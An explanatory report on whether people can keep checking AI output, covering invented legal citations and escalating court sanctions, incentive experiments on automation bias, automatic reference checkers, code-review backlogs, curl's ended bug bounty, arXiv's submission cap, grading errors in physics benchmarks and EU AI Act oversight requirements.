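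Before language models, an author who wanted to invent a convincing reference had to think of a title, choose plausible names and fit them to a journal and a year. This could easily take longer than finding a real paper, so only someone who meant to deceive had much reason to do it. A language model can produce 20 such references in seconds, and the author may not know that any of them are false. Editors and reviewers can therefore no longer assume that a detailed reference came from someone who had come across a real work, or at least another list that cited one.

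The older habit of copying references makes the problem of invented sources worse. When authors copy an invented reference from a published article, each new citation makes the nonexistent work look better established, and a search for its title starts to return results. Copying a misprinted page number does less harm because the reference still leads to a real paper.

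## Do penalties and verification rules make people check?

Rewards and penalties make people rely on AI less in some experiments and change nothing in others. US courts have raised penalties for citing invented cases from $5,000 in 2023 to more than $80,000 in 2026, but nobody has measured how many faulty filings this prevents. Florida now treats every signature on a court document as a promise that the cited cases exist, though lawyers were already supposed to check.

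### Holding people responsible

In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a flight-simulator study of whether accountability makes people more careful with an automated aid. *Check the box!* reports that automation bias fell when participants were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both goals give people a reason to catch the aid's mistakes, while being accountable only for speed would give them a reason to skip the check.

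By contrast, making professional pilots accountable didn't significantly change their performance in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more than the others did. The researchers didn't control who felt accountable, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way.

Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision seems to have little effect on how much they check. *Check the box!* had people choose between job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read that they were responsible for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. The result doesn't contradict the earlier flight experiment, because reading a statement about responsibility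 puts much less pressure on people than having to justify a decision to an employer.

### Paying for right answers

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, modelled a person who can either accept an AI's answer or do the work themselves. Accepting pays when

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

where λ is the cost of the work, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the work takes £3 worth of time, a right answer earns £10 and a wrong one costs £10. The person does better by accepting the AI's answer even if it is 15 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. If the penalty rises to £50, that margin shrinks to 5 points.

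Small penalties had a modest effect in the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, and could always decline to answer. The AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice on an average of 4.93 questions and got 17% right. Participants with no money at stake asked for advice on 5.44 questions and got 10% right. People without AI got 28% right with no money at stake.

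Even with money at stake, people with AI declined to answer only 2% of the time. They lost more than 6 cents per question on average, though answering "I don't know" would have cost nothing. In a second experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. These experiments measured whether people avoided the AI's advice, not whether they checked it against anything else.

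Shaw and Nave found a larger effect in *Tri-System Theory of Cognition*. They gave 450 people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this group got both money and feedback, and the feedback alone may have taught them that the chatbot made mistakes. People at work may not get such quick feedback; a lawyer, for example, may not learn for months that a case was invented.

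Two other experiments found no benefit from a bonus. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports shown on the same screen. Half the participants could win 75p if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for what counts as a valid figure. More motivation doesn't help much if people can't recognise the error. The bonus was also small, and most participants had no chance of winning it. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, a bonus for accuracy didn't raise overall accuracy or significantly reduce overreliance either.

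Beck and colleagues also found that extra work discourages people from reporting errors. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants did, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many experiments find automation bias because participants have no incentive to review the AI's advice. In the studies it covers, experts doing tasks from their own work showed little or no automation bias. But experts also know more, so motivation may not explain the difference.

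### Rewarding the appearance of a check

Holstein and colleagues also tested the effect of paying people to work independently. They asked 180 people to identify objects in distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and either accepted it or solved the task themselves. One group received a bonus for every image they solved correctly, and another received it only for images where the AI's confidence was low.

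| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 17% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for any image | 13% | 45% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 32% | 65.3% |

The bonus for any image made people look far more independent, but it also made them slightly less accurate. Some of their answers matched the AI's because they had reached the same conclusion on their own, but several participants admitted that they chose to "solve" images just to collect the money. The targeted bonus improved accuracy, mostly on images where people tend to do better than the AI, but it also slowed people down and made the work more demanding. Paying staff for each completed checklist could cause the same problem as the bonus for any image, because they can tick the boxes without looking at the evidence.

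### How court sanctions have grown

Charlotin records that in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel imposed a single $5,000 fine on the two lawyers and their firm and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes much larger penalties since then.

| Case | Main penalties |
|---|---|
| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, December 2025 | $10,000 from a lawyer and $49,500 from the law firm |
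| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, early 2026 | $15,000 from each lawyer, and over $30,000 for the other side's legal fees |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, March 2026 | Claims dismissed for good; $15,500, and over $94,000 in legal fees |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, March 2026 | Three-month suspension from one federal court; over $47,000 in legal fees |
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, March 2026 | Over $55,000 in legal fees; referral to the state bar, with a recommendation to find the lawyer incompetent to practise |

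UIC Law Library picked these cases because they were noteworthy, so they don't show what a typical lawyer pays. The totals depend partly on how much work the false citations caused, because most of the money reimburses opponents for their lawyers' time.

Courts penalized some people who had let someone else do the checking. In *Couvrette*, the local lawyer had to pay more than $14,000 of the fees for failing to "meaningfully participate" in the case. In *Jordan*, the firm paid almost five times as much as the lawyer. Penalizing a firm gives it a reason to check its lawyers' work, which a fine on one lawyer may not.

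### Do more cases mean that sanctions fail?

The number of recorded cases grew along with the penalties. US federal courts dealt with 367 in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. But more lawyers were using AI and courts were getting better at spotting invented cases, so the increase doesn't show that sanctions fail. If AI use doubled and sanctions halved the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases, the number of faulty filings would stay the same, but better detection would still raise the recorded total.

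Judges issued three of the orders in the table on 30 or 31 March 2026, so those orders can't have influenced anything filed before then. The number of new cases in Charlotin's database seems to have fallen since, as one would expect if large penalties worked, but Charlotin attributes most of the drop to better AI tools. Most people who file invented cases have no lawyer, so the threat of a suspended licence to practise doesn't apply to them.

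A larger fine also has little effect if few people get caught. Suppose a brief has a 5% chance of containing an invented case, and an hour's check would find it. If courts catch half of such briefs, checking saves an average of $125 in fines when the fine is $5,000 and $1,375 when it is $55,000. A lawyer whose hour is worth $300, and who thinks only about the fine, would check only in the second case. But if courts catch only one such brief in 20, checking saves about $138 even with the larger fine, which is less than the hour is worth. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, conclude from an economic model that making the users of an AI system liable for its hallucinations can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system.

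To find out whether sanctions or rules work, researchers could take random samples of filings from courts with different rules, before and after a change, and look up every citation. This would also find invented cases that nobody had noticed. If 1% of filings contained an invented case and a rule halved that share, researchers would need about 4,700 filings from courts with the rule and 4,700 from courts without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to ask lawyers how much they use AI, since a rule might reduce invented cases by discouraging AI use rather than by making people check.

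Florida's court archives may be a good place to try this, because before June 2026 several of the state's judicial circuits had their own AI rules and others didn't.

### Does a signature make people check?

Those circuits required people to disclose when they used AI in a court document and to certify that its contents were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced this "patchwork" with one statewide rule. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a court document in Florida thereby states that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that statement is false, a judge can give the signer a chance to respond and then impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Florida courts may no longer require people to disclose their use of AI.

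Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) notes that lawyers had to verify their citations long before AI. Florida lawyers already certified that they accepted responsibility for what they signed, according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026). Peter LoDuca made a similar promise under federal rules when he signed in *Mata*, but he hadn't read any of the cited cases. It is unclear why another certification would make such lawyers check.

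But the new promise is stricter. Under Florida's older wording, the signer states that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", so a lawyer who trusts ChatGPT could sign it honestly. The new statement about citations has no such qualification, so a lawyer can be sure it is true only by looking up the cases. The new promise also applies to people without lawyers, who may not have known they needed to check.

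Supporters of certification also argue that making a specific promise when filing reminds people to check. Florida's rule may be a poor reminder, because signing automatically counts as making the promise, even if the signer never sees the words. A certificate that people had to write or tick themselves would be a better reminder, but Florida has just stopped its local courts from requiring one for AI.

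The evidence on reminders is mixed. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, showing the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference, but lessons about typical errors helped. People who sign documents every week may also stop noticing a certificate, as many programmers stop noticing permission prompts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can become "ceremonial", take up scarce time, or make people more attached to a mistaken view.

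Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use could help judges decide which documents to examine more closely, but it doesn't require lawyers to check anything. If nearly every lawyer uses AI, nearly every document will carry the same notice, so the notice won't help judges choose. Lawyers who fear extra scrutiny also have a reason to hide their use of AI, which is much harder for a judge to prove than an invented case.

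### How an automatic reference checker works

Courts and publishers can also check references themselves. Charlotin has built a checker for court documents called PelAIkan. Tools of this kind generally work in three steps:

1. Extract: the software finds each reference in the document and splits it into parts, such as the case name, volume, page, court and year.
2. Look up: it searches a database for a decision at that volume and page, or for an article with that title.
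3. Compare: it tests whether the other details match the record, and flags the reference if they don't.

UNC Law Library reports that the legal database Lexis plans to label four kinds of suspected hallucination. Each kind is harder for software to detect than the one before it.

| What is false | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The citation | The database has no decision at that volume and page |
| The case name, attached to another case's citation | The name in the record is different |
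| A quotation from a real case | The words don't appear in the decision |
| What a real case decided | Someone has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the claim |

A lookup can usually settle whether a case exists, but a misdescribed case passes all three steps. Suppose a court allowed late claims only when the defendant had hidden evidence, and a brief cites the decision as allowing late claims in general. The name, page and year are all correct, and the brief may even quote the decision accurately. A language model could compare the brief's description with the decision, but it might misread the decision too. Similarly, participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues were much better at spotting a wrong digit than a misapplied rule.

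Lookups can also fail. A checker may flag a real case because the decision is unpublished or missing from a database, and it may accept an invented one. After Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his order, Lexis and its competitor Westlaw added its full text to their databases, with links from the citations inside it. Both later replaced the text with an image. They have also sometimes linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation.

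In Badalova and Mayr's test of tools that check academic references, the tool that caught nearly all the faulty references also flagged half of the sound ones. Even a tool that wrongly flagged only 1% of sound references would flag at least one in about 40% of honest papers with 50 references. In most of the conference audits, only 1% to 2% of papers had invented references. A conference, journal or preprint server that rejected papers or banned authors because of a flag alone would therefore mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. It needs someone to look up each flagged reference, and it should let authors respond before penalizing them, as Florida's courts must.

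With that safeguard, a publisher can enforce a rule more consistently than a court, because it can check every paper before accepting it, while judges often depend on the opposing side to notice an invented reference. When authors know an invented reference will almost certainly be found, even a mild penalty such as delayed acceptance gives them a reason to look up their references first.

Governments could do the same with the reports they buy by withholding payment until they have checked the references. Deloitte's Australian client got its partial refund only after an outsider had found the errors. A client can look up a report's references even when it can't easily see which tools the contractor's staff used.

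## Can human review keep up with the volume of AI output?

In the fields that keep the best records, human review isn't keeping up. At one software company, the number of code changes tripled as developers adopted AI, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Open-source projects, a leading archive of scientific papers and some judges have also complained that AI output takes more time to review than they have. More reviewers would help with volume, but some AI systems now produce work that even experts have trouble checking.

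### How a backlog grows

If a proper check takes ten minutes, one reviewer can check 48 items in an eight-hour day. If AI agents produce 400 items a day, the reviewer can either check 12% of them properly or spend 72 seconds on each.

It isn't obvious whether it is better to check 12% of the items fully or skim all 400. If a full check reveals 60% of errors, checking 12% of the items catches about 7% of all errors. Skimming every item for 72 seconds would catch more if it revealed at least 8% of errors, which is plausible when many are obvious. But skimming would miss nearly all the subtle ones.

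If 400 items arrive each day, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each can check 48 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 352 unchecked. After five days the backlog is 1,760 items, or almost 37 days of work. If *a* items arrive each day and the reviewer can check only a smaller number, *c*, the backlog after *t* days is (*a* − *c*) × *t*. The backlog grows without limit even if *a* is only slightly larger than *c*. With 50 arrivals a day, it would reach 500 items after 250 working days.

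Items can be delayed even when a reviewer has enough time to check them all, because work arrives unevenly and some items take longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, waiting and review together take an average of 1 ÷ (*c* − *a*) days per item, where *c* is the average number of items the reviewer can check in a day and *a* is the average number that arrive. For a reviewer who can check 48 items in an eight-hour day, that is one hour if 40 arrive each day and a full working day if 47 arrive.

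### Code review since coding agents spread

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that in June 2025 set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to review.

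| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled. The number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

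Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones without the label. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so they were probably waiting for a reviewer's attention. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

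The company's code didn't get noticeably worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but these measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in the summer of 2026. Of those asked whether AI-assisted coding had changed their ability to keep up with reviews, 56% said it had become harder and 22% said easier. Developers also reported more oversized changes and more pressure to review quickly. One said that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review". Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more common for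 47% of respondents and less common for 19%, by their own account.

In public projects, reviewers seem to become less demanding with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during seven months of 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30% to 37%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Some of this may have been reasonable if the agents improved. But the reviewers who became more lenient were also the ones who commented less, which fits with them looking less closely.

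Studies disagree about how much agent-written code gets no human review. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and AI agents were the only reviewers of most of the rest. About 16% had a recorded human review, though people may have read other pull requests without commenting.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging trend, with the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review falling from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for code written by people. However, for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. Agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's code, depending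 on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

### Bug reports that cost more to reject than to write

Many software projects run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. AI can write a plausible but false report in minutes, and a maintainer may need hours to find out that the flaw doesn't exist. If one report in 20 is real and each report takes three hours to investigate, maintainers spend 60 hours for every real flaw they find.

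The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, ended their bug bounty on 31 January 2026, as announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). According to LWN, a Linux news site, lead developer Daniel Stenberg had first tried gentler measures. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public worked a little better, but not well enough.

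In October 2026, even Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme because invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google had warned in March about a surge of reports that included hallucinated bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

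### arXiv's cap on submissions

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. In Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv reported 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024. They generated nearly 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Spending just ten minutes on each submission would take about 40 people working full time, and looking up every reference, as the conference auditors did, would take far longer.

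On 1 October, arXiv introduced a stricter limit of two papers a month for all submitters, which it called a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation tools. Gault (2026) reports that moderators were struggling to keep up. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. Five co-authors could therefore post ten papers a month by taking turns.

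Submissions to the preprint server still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Doubling in two years means growing by about 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed the increase slightly, though one month of data is too little to tell.

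### The burden on courts

Unlike a bug bounty program, a court can't stop accepting new submissions, so someone has to read what the parties file, even if it cites cases that don't exist.

Bloomberg Government quotes two US judges who complained that AI citation errors use up court resources. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who sits in one of the country's busiest court divisions, wrote that the division had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". The brief before her cited only one real case, which the other side had already cited. In New York, Lee Dunst found that five cases in a motion didn't exist. The court then had to study how other judges had punished such conduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

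These examples suggest that finding an invented case is often quicker than dealing with it. The judge must then ask for an explanation, consider the reply and write an order that could survive an appeal. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours this takes in total. The recorded incidents are few, but they come during a shortage of federal judges, and each one delays somebody else's case. Damien Charlotin, who counts the incidents, said in December 2025 that keeping up was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

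### When the reviewer may be the one who is wrong

More time doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell whether the work is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each.

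The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the experts' corrected solutions.

A reviewer who assumed that the human solution was right would have rejected the AI's correct work. The comparison was still a useful check because it showed the experts where to look, and they could then recognise their mistakes. But it required a human solution, which takes far longer to produce than the AI's answer.

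A larger audit found many more errors of this kind. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to examine 308 apparent errors by AI models on six physics tests. Only 19 were real mistakes by a model. Another 194 came from flawed questions or wrong official solutions, and 95 from the grading. In one case, the grading software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as the equivalent (√6/18)P. In four of the tests, the physicists examined only questions on which the graders had rejected all the model's attempts. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how often graders accept wrong answers, which is usually the greater danger when people review AI output.

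Reviewers may also lack information they need. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of the developers asked said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said this happened less often. Reviewers often turn to AI instead. Asked how they use AI in reviews, 79% of developers said it helps them understand the change. But if an AI's summary leaves out a problem, someone who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it.

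### Can people safely examine less?

Random sampling is the simplest way to use limited review time. If 2% of items are bad, a reviewer who draws 48 at random has a 62% chance of including at least one bad item (1 − 0.98⁴⁸). If the reviewer recognizes only 60% of the bad items drawn, the chance of finding at least one falls to 44%.

Sampling is good for estimating how common errors are, and it can show that a whole batch needs redoing, but it stops few individual errors. If 8 of the day's 400 items are bad, a reviewer who samples 48 will examine one of them on average and let seven through. Sampling also gives almost no protection against rare disasters. If one command in 10,000 is destructive, a daily sample of 48 will include one about every 208 working days.

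Reviewers can catch more errors by checking the riskiest items first, but only if they can tell which items those are. Suppose software places six of the eight bad items among the 48 it sends to the reviewer. That is far better than chance, but nobody checks the other two. The reviewer could look for such misses by also checking eight of the remaining 352 items at random each day, but it would take about 22 working days on average to find one.

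The clues that once helped people judge risk may no longer work. Developers told Newman and colleagues that they used to review code less rigorously when they knew its author usually wrote good code. Now they often don't know how much of the code the author wrote or even read, so one developer reviews every change as if an intern had written it.

AI reviewers can examine everything, and most developers in the same survey said AI had made their reviews better and faster. But developers who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with too much to review are more likely to use AI.

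An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the output, like an agent that tests its own code. A reviewer that catches 80% of errors on average could miss nearly all the errors its own model tends to make. Using a different model should help, but models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same errors.

AI reviewers can add work too. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that developers merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. The researchers also looked at 98 closed pull requests with only AI reviews, and in most of them no more than 30% of the AI's comments were useful. The lower merge rate doesn't prove that AI reviews are worse, since projects may leave their least important changes to AI.

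Formal proof can replace nearly all of the checking in mathematics. The author writes every step in a language that a computer can test, and a small program called a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. In 2012, after about six years of work, a team led by mathematician Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an algebra result whose original proof runs to about 255 pages. AI systems can now produce such proofs too. Chandra and colleagues cite a formal proof that OpenAI released in September 2026 with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

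Nobody has to read such a proof line by line, but someone still has to check that the computer proved the right statement. Suppose an AI proves that its program for sorting a list always returns the items in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement must also require the program to return all the original items. Checking a statement and its definitions is far quicker than reading a proof of hundreds of pages, but it takes expertise. Most AI output, such as a letter to a patient or a summary of a meeting, has no precise statement to prove.

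Of these measures, only limiting output reduces the amount of work to examine, but it also keeps out useful work. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl. Anyone who finds a real flaw can still report it, but without a reward some may not bother. arXiv's cap also delays a researcher who has three good papers ready in the same month.

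Newman and colleagues instead recommend requiring the person who generated the code to do more of the work, for example by going through an AI review before asking a colleague for one. This works less well if authors just pass the comments back to their agent, as some interviewees complained they do.

### What this means for rules that require a human in the loop

Many laws and company policies allow AI to make or recommend decisions as long as a person can step in. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone can repay a loan. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers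 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee or sets a minimum time for each. A trained recruiter with the power to reject any of an AI's recommendations could still have only 72 seconds for each applicant. A regulator might decide that this isn't effective oversight, but the Act sets no threshold for it.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

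The power to override an AI also helps only if the overseer can tell when the AI is wrong. In the physics tests, always deferring to the official solution would have replaced many right answers with wrong ones. This is less of a concern in hiring or lending, where the system may be biased or lack information that a person has.

Software organisations already disagree about whether a human should have to approve AI output. Newman and colleagues describe the company StrongDM, which tells its agents that people must not review code, and researchers who have declared "the end of code review". However, the security organisation OWASP and the developers of the Debian operating system require human review of every change, both for security and because they want a person to be responsible.

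Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied supports both sides. Human review became less common, yet changes were undone no more often, which suggests that much of the earlier review was unnecessary, at least for preventing faults that show up quickly. But half of all pull requests still had a human approval without a comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and others may have just clicked the button, but both would count as oversight under a policy that required only a human approval.

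Those who think oversight can work want organisations to manage it more actively. He et al. advise companies to set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Yu et al. suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. Agarwal et al., who built their theory of code review from what developers write online, argue that AI's effect depends on the team's expertise and how it organises its reviews.

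An organisation could also measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors, as many of the experiments on AI advice did. Adding two faulty items to the 48 a reviewer checks each day would take about 4% of the reviewer's time and provide 40 tests in 20 working days. The organisation would have to remove every planted error afterwards, including those the reviewer approved.
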